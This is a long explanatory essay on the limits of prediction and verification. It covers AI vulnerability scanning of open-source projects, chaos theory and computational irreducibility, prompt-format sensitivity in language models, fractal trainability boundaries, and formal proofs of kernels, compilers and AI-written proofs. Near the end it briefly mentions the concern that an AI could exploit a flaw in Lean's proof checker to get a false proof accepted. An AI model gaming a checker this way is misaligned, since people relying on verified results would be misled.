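Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models found over 29,000 candidate flaws in six months of scanning important open-source projects. People had been able to review only about 6,000 of them, and Anthropic described human checking as the bottleneck. Repeatable execution makes part of this checking easier. If a tool supplies an input that crashes a deterministic program, a reviewer can run the program on that input and see the crash, even if the language model that found the flaw would not give the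 same answer twice. The reviewer still has to decide whether an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. Seven months after the start of Project Glasswing, the programme behind these scans, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings but marked only 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September, the ledger had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Poireault (2026) reported on VulnCheck's count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

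The comparison makes the repair rate look worse than it is, because most of the findings were candidates that no person had confirmed. The ledger also covers only open-source projects. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and repair flaws in their own products without this appearing in the ledger. But some reports that reached maintainers were of little use to them. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

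Even a confirmed flaw can take much longer to repair than to demonstrate. One input is enough to prove that a program crashes, but to change the code safely, a maintainer must know what the surrounding lines are for and which other parts of the program rely on them. That knowledge may be as hard to find as the forgotten check in the NATS software.

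## Why fixed rules do not always allow prediction

An engineer who had thought of the right flight plan could have predicted that it would stop the NATS software. But with some deterministic systems, people can know every rule and still be unable to predict what will happen. To predict a chaotic system, such as the weather, they would need to know its present state more exactly than anyone can measure it. In a computationally irreducible system, people may know the present state exactly, but they can find a later state only by running the system or doing an equally long calculation.

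### How small errors grow

One of the simplest chaotic systems is a single line of arithmetic:

x → 4x(1 - x)

This rule, or map, turns a number between 0 and 1 into another, which becomes the next input. The table shows the results for two starting values that differ by 0.001.

| Step | First sequence | Second sequence | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.298 | 0.009 |
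| 5 | 0.585 | 0.546 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.129 | 0.273 |
| 9 | 0.962 | 0.449 | 0.513 |

By step 9, the first sequence no longer helps predict the second. The gap between them sometimes shrinks, as it did at step 6, but small gaps double on average. We can see why by writing x as sin²θ. The next value is then 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it.

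The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures this growth. It is the average natural logarithm of the factor by which a small error grows in one step, so for this map it is ln 2, or about 0.693. If the starting error is δ and a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast remains useful for about

n = ln(Δ/δ) / λ

steps. This number is the prediction horizon. A starting error of 10^-10 grows to the size of the whole range in about 33 steps. Measuring the start 1,000 times more accurately adds only 10 steps, because 2^10 is about 1,000. To double the horizon to 66 steps, the forecaster would have to measure ten billion times more accurately.

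Not every deterministic map behaves like this. With a 2 in place of the 4, the map is just as deterministic, but every starting value between 0 and 1 leads to 0.5, and errors in the starting value die away.

### Lorenz's model of convection

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same kind of growth in a simplified model of convection, the circulation in a layer of fluid heated from below. The model has three equations:

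dX/dt = 10(Y - X)

dY/dt = 28X - Y - XZ

dZ/dt = XY - (8/3)Z

X stands for the strength and direction of the circulation, Y for the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z for how far the temperature departs from changing evenly between bottom and top. The equations include no randomness or outside disturbance. Lorenz solved them step by step on a computer. For about 1,650 steps, the flow swung back and forth regularly, a little more strongly each time. It then began to reverse direction at irregular intervals.

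Lorenz noticed that the height of each peak in Z almost completely determined the height of the next. Someone who had never seen the equations could therefore have made good short-range forecasts from past data. But when Lorenz replaced this relation with a simpler, idealised one, a difference of ε between two sequences became 2^k × ε after k peaks. This is the same doubling as in the map above, and it would make long-range forecasts fail whether or not the forecaster knew the equations.

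Lorenz also argued more generally that, apart from some cases he thought unrealistic, a system that stays within a limited range of states but never settles into nearly repeating its past must amplify small differences. Such a system must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then go on to repeat its past almost exactly.

Weather observations always contain errors and gaps, so Lorenz concluded that precise forecasts of the very distant future were probably impossible. He wrote that the limit could conceivably be "a few days or a few centuries" away. The word "chaos" does not appear in his paper, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*.

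### When no shortcut is known

The map x → 4x(1 - x) is hard to predict only because nobody can measure the starting value exactly. If the starting value is written as sin²(θ), each step doubles the angle, so the value after n steps is sin²(2^n × θ). Someone who knew θ exactly could calculate the value at step 1,000 without calculating the 999 values before it.

Computational irreducibility, an idea that the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram developed, is the opposite case. His favourite example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton of this kind is a row of black and white cells, and a fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. In Rule 30, a cell becomes black if exactly one of these statements is true:

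- Its left neighbour is black.
- The cell itself or its right neighbour is black, or both are.

With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell grows like this in the first four steps:

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

Anyone can learn the rule in a minute and check these rows by hand. The left side of the pattern stays fairly regular, but the middle column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, looks random as far as anyone has computed it.

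In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the center column of the Rule 30 cellular automaton: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white cells occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell always takes at least about n units of work. Running the automaton directly to find that cell takes about n² cell updates. The first billion cells show no repetition, and 500,025,038 of them are black, but neither fact proves anything about later cells.

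Seven years later, mathematicians had answered only part of the first question. In *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, Condrey (2026) proved that the column can't become all black or all white from some point on. It was still unknown whether the column could settle into a longer repeating pattern, even one as simple as alternating black and white.

Rule 30 may therefore have a shortcut that nobody has found. The digits of π are a warning here. As Wolfram recounts, people assumed until the 1990s that nobody could find a late digit without first calculating all the earlier ones, and in 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a way to do it. (The work still grows at least in proportion to the digit's position.)

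### Rule 110 can run any program

Cook's *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* proves that a similar automaton, Rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, given the right starting row.

The proof, as Wolfram Science explains, shows that Rule 110 can imitate every cyclic tag system, a class already known to include universal systems. A cyclic tag system has a string of Ys and Ns and a list of shorter strings, which it cycles through in order. At each step it removes the first letter of the main string and, if that letter was Y, adds the current item on the list to the end.

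Suppose that the list is YYY, N and the main string starts as Y:

1. The system removes Y and adds YYY, which leaves YYY.
2. It removes Y and adds N, which leaves YYN.
3. It removes Y and adds YYY, which leaves YNYYY.
4. It removes Y and adds N, which leaves NYYYN.
5. It removes N and adds nothing, which leaves YYYN.

This example does nothing useful, but with a longer list and the right starting string, the same procedure can run any program. In Rule 110, small patterns called gliders travel along the row. Cook found groups of gliders that represent the letters and the list, and whose collisions reproduce each step of the procedure. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that this imitation causes only a polynomial delay, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the original running time.

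Rule 110 can simulate any program, so a general method for jumping far ahead in Rule 110 would work for every program. Computer scientists have proved that some problems take a great many steps no matter how they are programmed, so no such method can exist. Some questions about what Rule 110 will eventually do cannot be answered by any general method, even with unlimited time.

These limits apply to methods that must work for every starting row. Many rows are easy to predict. An all-white row, for example, stays white forever. Cook's proof shows how hard the worst cases are, but not how often they come up in practice.

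### What people can still predict

Often a useful forecast doesn't require the exact state. For almost every starting value of the map x → 4x(1 - x), about 20% of the values it produces are below 0.1, 20% are above 0.9, and only 13% are between 0.4 and 0.6. A forecaster can use these frequencies as odds for the value at step 100 even when the value itself can't be predicted.

Large systems can be predictable overall even when their details are not. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10^25 air molecules in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the room's temperature and pressure follow simple laws. Lorenz noted that the statistics of turbulent flow are often regular even though its details are not. Weather forecasters use this by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in 30 of 50 runs,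 they can forecast a 60% chance of rain, and they can use the spread between the runs to tell when a forecast is no longer reliable.

Something similar can work for cellular automata. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler rules that describe an automaton on a larger scale. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and checked whether any rule for the blocks matched the original. A rule matched if grouping the cells and then running it always gave the same result as running the original rule and then grouping the cells.

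Israeli and Goldenfeld's best example is the cellular automaton Rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns. They divided its row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. Every three steps of Rule 146 then correspond to one step of Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. This makes the large-scale behaviour easy to predict. A run of nine black blocks shrinks to seven, then five, three, one and none, which takes 15 steps of the original rule. The forecast leaves out all the small-scale detail.

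The researchers tried all 256 automata of this simple type and found larger-scale versions of 240. The automata are less predictable than that figure suggests, because the new rule is often as complicated as the old one. The researchers found no larger-scale version of the other 16, including Rule 30, and could not tell whether a longer search would have succeeded. Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible.

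The only simple version of Rule 110 they found correctly predicts that the sequence 01010 will never appear after the first row, but it reveals almost nothing about the rest of the pattern. *Prediction* overstates their result when it cites their work as showing that Rule 110 "becomes relatively simple and predictable". The work shows that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but not that the features people care about will be predictable.

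### How to steer a chaotic system

People can also control some chaotic systems that they can't predict far ahead. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to do this with very small adjustments. A chaotic system typically passes close to many states or cycles that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. All of them are unstable, so the system soon drifts away. The method is to choose one, wait until the system comes near it, and then nudge the system back each time it starts to leave.

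Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, explain the method with the map x → rx(1 - x), where r is a setting that an operator can adjust slightly. At r = 3.9 the map is chaotic. It has a fixed point, a value that the map leaves unchanged, at 1 - 1/3.9, or about 0.744. If x is a small distance d from the fixed point and the operator changes r by a small amount Δr, the distance at the next step is roughly

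-1.9 × d + 0.191 × Δr

The first term makes the fixed point unstable. Without control, each step nearly doubles x's distance from the fixed point and moves x to the other side. If x is 0.005 too high and the operator does nothing, x will be about 0.0095 too low at the next step and about 0.018 too high at the step after that. To cancel the deviation, the operator needs 0.191 × Δr to equal 0.0095, so Δr is about 0.05. Raising r from 3.9 to 3.95 for one step leaves x about 0.0002 from the fixed point, and much smaller adjustments can then keep it there.

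If the operator can't change r by more than 0.05, control works only when x is within about 0.005 of the fixed point. If the map's values were spread evenly, about one in 100 would land there. Boccaletti and colleagues show that halving the permitted change doubles the average wait before control can start. Random noise can also knock the system away from the fixed point, and the operator then has to wait for it to return.

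Ott and colleagues regarded chaos as a potential advantage. Since a chaotic system passes near many cycles, an operator can pick the most useful one and later switch to another, using only small adjustments. A system that had settled into a single stable cycle would need a much larger push to change its behavior. The operator doesn't need the system's equations, and can use past measurements to find the cycles and learn how the system responds near them. Experimenters have applied such methods to lasers, electronic circuits, a chemical reaction and a rabbit's heart.

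Such control does not require long-range prediction. The operator only has to predict the system's behavior one step ahead, close to one state, but also has to measure the system continually and be able to act in time. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still considered the control of patterns spread over space, as in turbulent flow, an open problem.

### How far this applies to neural networks

A neural network running on a computer is not chaotic in the strict sense, because chaos requires a continuous range of states, with no smallest difference between them, and a computer has only finitely many. Lorenz pointed out that a calculation that stays within bounds and stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits must eventually repeat itself, though this rarely matters when the possible states far outnumber the steps it runs.

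Storing numbers with a limited number of digits sometimes greatly changes how a rule behaves. Suppose a program stores a fraction in 50 binary digits, doubles it repeatedly, and drops the whole-number part each time. This rule is chaotic for exact numbers. In the program, each doubling removes one of the stored digits, so the value is exactly 0 after at most 50 steps.

People who use language models don't have Lorenz's measurement problem either, because text consists of separate characters and a person can know a prompt exactly. If execution is repeatable, a developer can run a copy of the model on that prompt in a safe test environment and learn exactly what the live system will answer. Nobody can test a copy of the atmosphere this way. The test still requires running the model, however, and it helps only with prompts that someone has thought of in advance.

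Small differences can still grow while a language model writes. When two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and so change everything after it. Two answers stay identical until this happens, whereas differences in the map double steadily. No single exponent therefore gives a prediction horizon for a language model.

The final answer can also be much more stable than the wording, as Xin and colleagues found when they varied the load on a server. Predicting the answer is easier than predicting every word, for much the same reason that a room's temperature is easier to predict than the path of a molecule.

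An essay on Hyperdimensional argues that neural networks are computationally irreducible and may therefore never be perfectly explainable. According to the essay, training, like evolution, searches for whatever works without following a plan that people could understand, so there may be no simple account of the result. The essay warns regulators not to demand complete explanations.

It is plausible that nobody can obtain a large model's exact output with much less computation than the model itself uses, but the argument for this is an analogy, not a proof about any trained network. The limit also matters less than it seems to, because most practical questions are not about exact outputs. A beginner can't predict a strong chess program's moves but can safely predict losing to it. A bank's regulator may want to know whether a higher income ever lowers an applicant's score, which is a question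 about a general pattern. According to the essay itself, engineers will probably make neural networks fairly predictable, and perhaps very predictable.

### How the format of a prompt changes the answer

The same request can reach a model in many forms. One person may write "Question:" before a question, another may write "QUESTION -", and a third may start a new line. Five choices of punctuation, four of capitalisation and three of spacing give one question 60 possible formats, all of which a human reader would treat alike.

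In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested whether small changes to a prompt can greatly change a language model's accuracy. They gave several open models prompts with a few solved examples and changed only the formatting. For LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between the best and worst formats. Models remained sensitive to formatting even when they were larger, were given more examples or had been trained to follow instructions.

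The 76-point difference is the largest in the study, not a typical one, and LLaMA-2-13B is a small model from 2023, so the figure is not an estimate of how much the far stronger models of 2026 vary. The finding about comparisons between models may hold for longer. Scores for each format were only weakly correlated between models, so a format that suited one model was often a poor choice for another. If testers compare two models using a single format, the format may decide which one scores higher.

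With greedy decoding and exact repetition, a model would give the same answer to each prompt format every time, but its answers to different formats could still disagree. A tester who used only one format would get a perfectly stable score and not see that another format would have produced a very different one. To find out, the tester has to try several formats and report the range of scores.

### The boundary between successful and failed training

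Training resembles textbook chaos more than answering a prompt does, because it repeats the same kind of update thousands of times or more. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. If it is too high, the updates overshoot and the errors grow until training fails.

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped where this happens. He used a network with 272 weights in two layers and gave each layer its own learning rate. Every run used the same starting weights and data. For each combination of the two rates, he trained the network for 500 or sometimes 1,000 steps and recorded whether training succeeded. Each map has 4,096 × 4,096 points, or nearly 17 million combinations. He zoomed in on the boundary between success and failure about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

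The boundary between successful and failed training was a fractal, with new detail at every scale over a range of more than ten billion to one. Near such a boundary, training may succeed with one learning rate and fail with another that differs only in the tenth digit, and a third rate between them may do either. Fractals like the Mandelbrot set arise in a similar way, from repeating a simple formula and marking where the results stay bounded.

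Sohl-Dickstein found fine detail in the boundary in all six versions of the experiment, including one in which each update used a random sample of the data. He was surprised that this randomness did not blur it. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a shape that fills the map has dimension 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports that the boundary's estimated dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98.

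This can happen even with a simple network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports fractal boundaries after adding a simple wave to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The boundaries appeared once the wave was strong enough that the loss was no longer a single smooth bowl. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* extends the work to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and describes their boundaries as "fractal-like".

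Most learning rates are far from the boundary, and their outcomes are easy to predict. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to magnify, and he pointed out that some parts of the boundary are not fractal. For example, when the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, only the second layer learns, and an exact formula describes its training. But the best settings are often close to ones that make training fail, so engineers who want fast training have a reason to work near the boundary. They can watch the loss during training rather than predict the outcome of the whole run from its settings. If the loss starts to climb, they can go back to a saved copy of the weights and continue with a lower learning rate.

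## What formal proofs establish about ordinary programs

Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all, and for some programs nobody can find the exact output without running them. People can still prove that a statement about a program is true for every input. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it is supposed to do. A computer usually checks each step of the proof. The program doesn't have to be deterministic. The proof covers only what the specification mentions, and it holds only if its assumptions about the rest of the system are true.

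### How a proof covers every input

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, describes the difference between testing and formal proof as one between "exists" and "forall" claims. A failed test shows that the program goes wrong on at least one input, while a proof shows that it meets its specification on all inputs.

This short program adds up a list of n numbers, a[0] to a[n-1]:

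```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The program's specification is that it stops and that total is then the sum of all n numbers. A proof has to cover every possible n, so it relies on an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop, rather than following the loop round by round. Here the invariant is that total is the sum of the first i numbers and i is at most n.

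1. At the start, i and total are both 0, and the sum of no numbers is 0.
2. If the invariant is true and i is less than n, the program adds the next number to total and 1 to i. The invariant is then true for the new i.
3. The loop ends only when i is no longer less than n. Since i is at most n, it must equal n, so total is the sum of the whole list.
4. The difference n - i falls by 1 in each round and can't go below 0, so the loop does end.

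These four steps cover lists of every length, but they describe a model of the program in which numbers can be any size. Like Bentley's proof of binary search, they leave out the limit on 32-bit integers, so the real program can violate its specification even though the proof contains no mistake.

If the model includes 32-bit arithmetic, step 2 fails unless the specification limits the inputs. For example, if the list has at most 1,000 numbers, each between 0 and 2 million, the total never exceeds 2 billion, which fits in 32 bits, so the proof works.

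Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) check each step of a proof like this. Finding the steps is much harder than checking them. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, finds many of the steps automatically. But Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that users often still have to supply loop invariants and other hints, which requires knowledge of logic that most developers lack.

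### What the halting problem rules out

No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. This result goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

Suppose that someone has written halts(p, x), which always answers correctly whether program p stops when given input x. Someone else can then use it to write a program called contrary(p):

- If halts(p, p) answers yes, run forever.
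- If halts(p, p) answers no, stop at once.

A program is text, so `contrary` can take its own text as input. If `halts` predicts that `contrary` will stop on this input, `contrary` runs forever. If `halts` predicts that it will run forever, `contrary` stops. `halts` is wrong in both cases, so no program can always predict correctly whether a program will stop.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Behaviour here means which output, if any, the program gives for each input. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

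"Returns 0 for every input" is one such property. Suppose zero(q) could always tell whether a program q has it. To find out whether p stops on x, someone could write a program q that ignores its input, runs p on x and then returns 0. If p stops on x, q returns 0 for every input. If p doesn't stop, q never returns anything. So zero(q) would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. For any other property that a never-ending program lacks, the last step of q can imitate a program that has the property. If a never-ending program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.

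Every program in these arguments is deterministic, so determinism does not guarantee that a general method can answer questions about a program's behaviour.

The theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right yes-or-no answer for every program. It is still possible to prove something about a particular program, such as the one that sums a list. A general checker is also possible if it sometimes answers "don't know", or if it rejects some safe programs along with all the unsafe ones.

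They also don't apply to machines with a fixed amount of memory, which in principle include all real computers. A deterministic machine with 20 bits of memory and no further input has 2^20 possible states, or about a million. If it is still running after that many steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same cycle forever. If the machine makes random choices, a checker can list every state those choices could lead to, and there are still at most 2^20 of them. Either method would take far too long for a machine with a kilobyte of memory.

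### The seL4 kernel

The microkernel seL4 is one of the best-known verified programs. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, and a microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always follow a specification of what each operation should do.

The team described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification states what each operation does, the executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures, and the C code is the fast version that runs. They then proved that whenever a lower level takes a step, the level above allows a matching step. Many properties of the abstract specification, which is a third the size of the C code, therefore carry over to the C code. According to the proof, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite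 loop, and malformed requests can't subvert it, even if the programs running on it are malicious.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About 11 of those went into the seL4 proof itself, and the other 9 into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years.

The team spent most of its effort proving invariants, more than 150 in all. For example, the kernel keeps some lists in which each item points to the next item and the previous one, and an invariant might be that all the backward pointers lead to the right items. The team had to prove such an invariant for all the kernel's code, not just the code that edits the lists, because code anywhere in the kernel might overwrite a pointer by mistake.

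XCON's maintainers faced a similar problem when a new rule changed the effect of old ones, but they had to notice the interaction themselves. With a proof, the checker rejects a change until someone has dealt with every invariant it affects. That can take a lot of work, depending on the change. When the seL4 team added an operation that combined several existing ones, updating the proof took one person less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

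Before work on the C proof began in earnest, student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another type of chip had uncovered 16 defects. Verification uncovered another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. In one case, the hardware used the value 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but a line of code checked for 0.

Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct, and that the kernel managed the processor's caches properly. Later proofs also covered the compiled program.

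"seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" concedes a cynic's point that proving code meets its specification shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. seL4's white paper accordingly calls the kernel "bug free" with respect to its specification. A proof that Ariane 5's guidance software met its specification would not have saved the rocket, because the specification was wrong.

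### Proofs about programs that involve chance

The abstract specification of seL4 is nondeterministic, meaning that where several results would be acceptable, it allows any of them. For example, it lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, or an idle one, to run next. The executable specification replaces this choice with a fixed rule based on priorities and turns. A kernel that picked among the ready threads at random would also meet the abstract specification. Someone who knows only that specification can predict that the next thread will be one of those allowed, but not which one.

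The proof also allows user programs to change their own memory in any way at any time, and hardware that the team had not modelled in detail to change its own state arbitrarily. This makes the proof stronger, because it relies on fewer assumptions about how users and devices will behave.

Cock, Klein and Sewell (2008) developed the logic for this kind of reasoning and used it on a model of seL4. To prove that a statement is true after an operation, the verifier must show that it is true for every result the operation could have. The same rule covers deterministic operations, which have only one possible result.

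The same approach works for programs that make random choices. Quicksort, a common sorting method, can pick a number from a list at random, put the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, and then do the same with each part. The proof that the list ends up in order doesn't depend on which numbers the program picks, so it covers every series of random choices.

Other proofs give an exact limit on how often a randomized program can be wrong. Suppose a program has to check whether A × B = C for three large square matrices (grids of numbers) without redoing the full multiplication. It can fill a column r with random 0s and 1s and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is correct, the two results always match.

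If C is wrong, the difference D = A × B - C has at least one nonzero entry D_ij. Row i of D × r is D_ij × r_j plus terms that don't involve r_j. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two values of r_j can make the total 0. The check therefore misses the error at most half the time, and 20 independent checks all miss it less than once in a million. This is true for all matrices, provided the 0s and 1s in r are fair and independent.

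Determinism can make proofs easier because it leaves fewer cases to consider. Klein and colleagues describe proofs about programs whose parts run at the same time as much harder than proofs about programs that do one thing at a time, so they restricted seL4 to one processor and let interrupts take effect only at a few chosen points.

### Faults in and around verified programs

CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions, and its developers have proved that the translation preserves the code's meaning. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes it as one of the first major successes of large-scale software verification. According to Dafny, CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

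In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers, including the partly verified CompCert, on randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert (recounted in Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*). The CompCert bugs were in parts that the proof didn't cover. Yang's team found none in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, although the other compilers had bugs in theirs.

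Fonseca and colleagues looked for similar faults in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and follows a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs in more than eight months of reading and testing the code.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
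| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could report success when the prover had crashed |
| Protocols | 0 | |

The researchers had searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to program correctly. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 such mistakes. The researchers advise against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. But the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

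One of the 11 shim-layer bugs appeared when the server ran code generated from a verified function. To find the entries that another server had missed, the function called itself once for each entry. If the other server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed. The proof did not cover memory use, just as the simple proof about summing a list did not cover the size limit on integers.

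IronFleet's code ensured that each request took effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove this protection, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee. But most users would expect it and could easily assume that "verified" covered it.

The fault in the build tool was more basic. The tool checked for the verifier's summary message but ignored a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. When the prover crashed, the tool would accept any program, even one that asserted something false.

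Verification still gives a system extra protection. A programming mistake that could by itself make ordinary software fail survives in verified code only if a fault in the specification or the tools hides it. To look for such faults, Fonseca and colleagues wrote a program that damages verified code and checks whether the code still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be missing something.

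Sometimes a proof covers a program's design but not its code. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, describes faults in programs that implement Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. Programmers had written the code separately, so a proof about the protocol could not catch their mistakes in implementing it.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has made proofs much easier to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

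The project started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that pass large numbers of generated inputs to a library to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 of these programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 MB can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the program). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs apply to versions compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and rely on a model of that processor and of Linux.

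The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in the widely used XML-reading library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

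A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A decompression library could return an empty file every time, for example. Claude proved a stronger property of the zlib code in the Linux kernel, that it follows RFC 1950, the published standard for that compression format.

Proofs about compiled code don't have to assume that the compiler is correct. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as a main reason for verifying compiled code. It presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V processors but harder to model. Keles points out that people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

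Google DeepMind has applied formal proof to encryption. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole code library.

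Kleppmann's *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025) argues that nobody needs to read millions of lines of proof, because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid step, however the AI came up with it. People can therefore be certain of some facts about how a program behaves on inputs nobody has tried, even if they don't understand why it works.

The argument is sound for the steps of the proof, but people still have to check the tools and assumptions the proof relies on, as the fault in IronFleet's build tool showed. Lean accepts axioms, statements that a user adds without proof, and a false axiom can make anything provable. The Ethereum Foundation audited a Lean proof about SP1, a system for producing cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The proof assumed the correctness of Lean's checker, of a translation of the official RISC-V specification,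 and of certain lookup tables, among other things. Keles reports that people now also consider whether an AI could have exploited a flaw in Lean's checker to get a false proof accepted.

### Who checks the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work is deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude describe a software toolkit in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this a very good way to find bugs but argue that it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, because a proof applies only to its own model of the code and its specification.

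AI can also write specifications. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* tested Claude on CLEVER, a set of small programming problems in Lean, and found that it wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of them. CLEVER's automatic scoring, which compares each specification with a reference version, accepted 81.3% on the problems whose reference versions were correct. Some of the reference versions were wrong, even though the benchmark was made for testing specifications.

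A specification can easily omit a necessary requirement. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Those two requirements are enough for sorting, and a reader can check them in a few seconds.

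For much other software, nobody can write such a complete list. Keles argues that correctness gets harder to define the closer software is to its users. A specification can state exactly what a database should return after someone stores a record. A user interface also has to be clear and pleasant to use, and no formula defines those qualities.

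## What formal proofs establish about neural networks

A trained neural network is a long formula with fixed numbers, so people can prove statements about it that hold for every input in a given range. In 2026, verification tools did this for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Most of the statements proved are narrow, such as that the network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly. Nobody knows how to write "the answer is honest" in a form that a tool could prove.

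### What people can specify

The most common property is local robustness. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input whose numbers each differ from those in x by at most δ. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each usually one of 256 brightness levels. If δ is one level, each number can go up, go down or stay the same, so one proof covers up to 3^3072 images, a number greater than 10^1,465.

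Robustness is different from repeatability. A repeatable network always gives the same image the same label, but it may change the label when one pixel gets slightly brighter. A robust network can still be wrong. If it mistakes a lorry for a ship, a robustness proof shows that it makes the same mistake on all neighbouring images.

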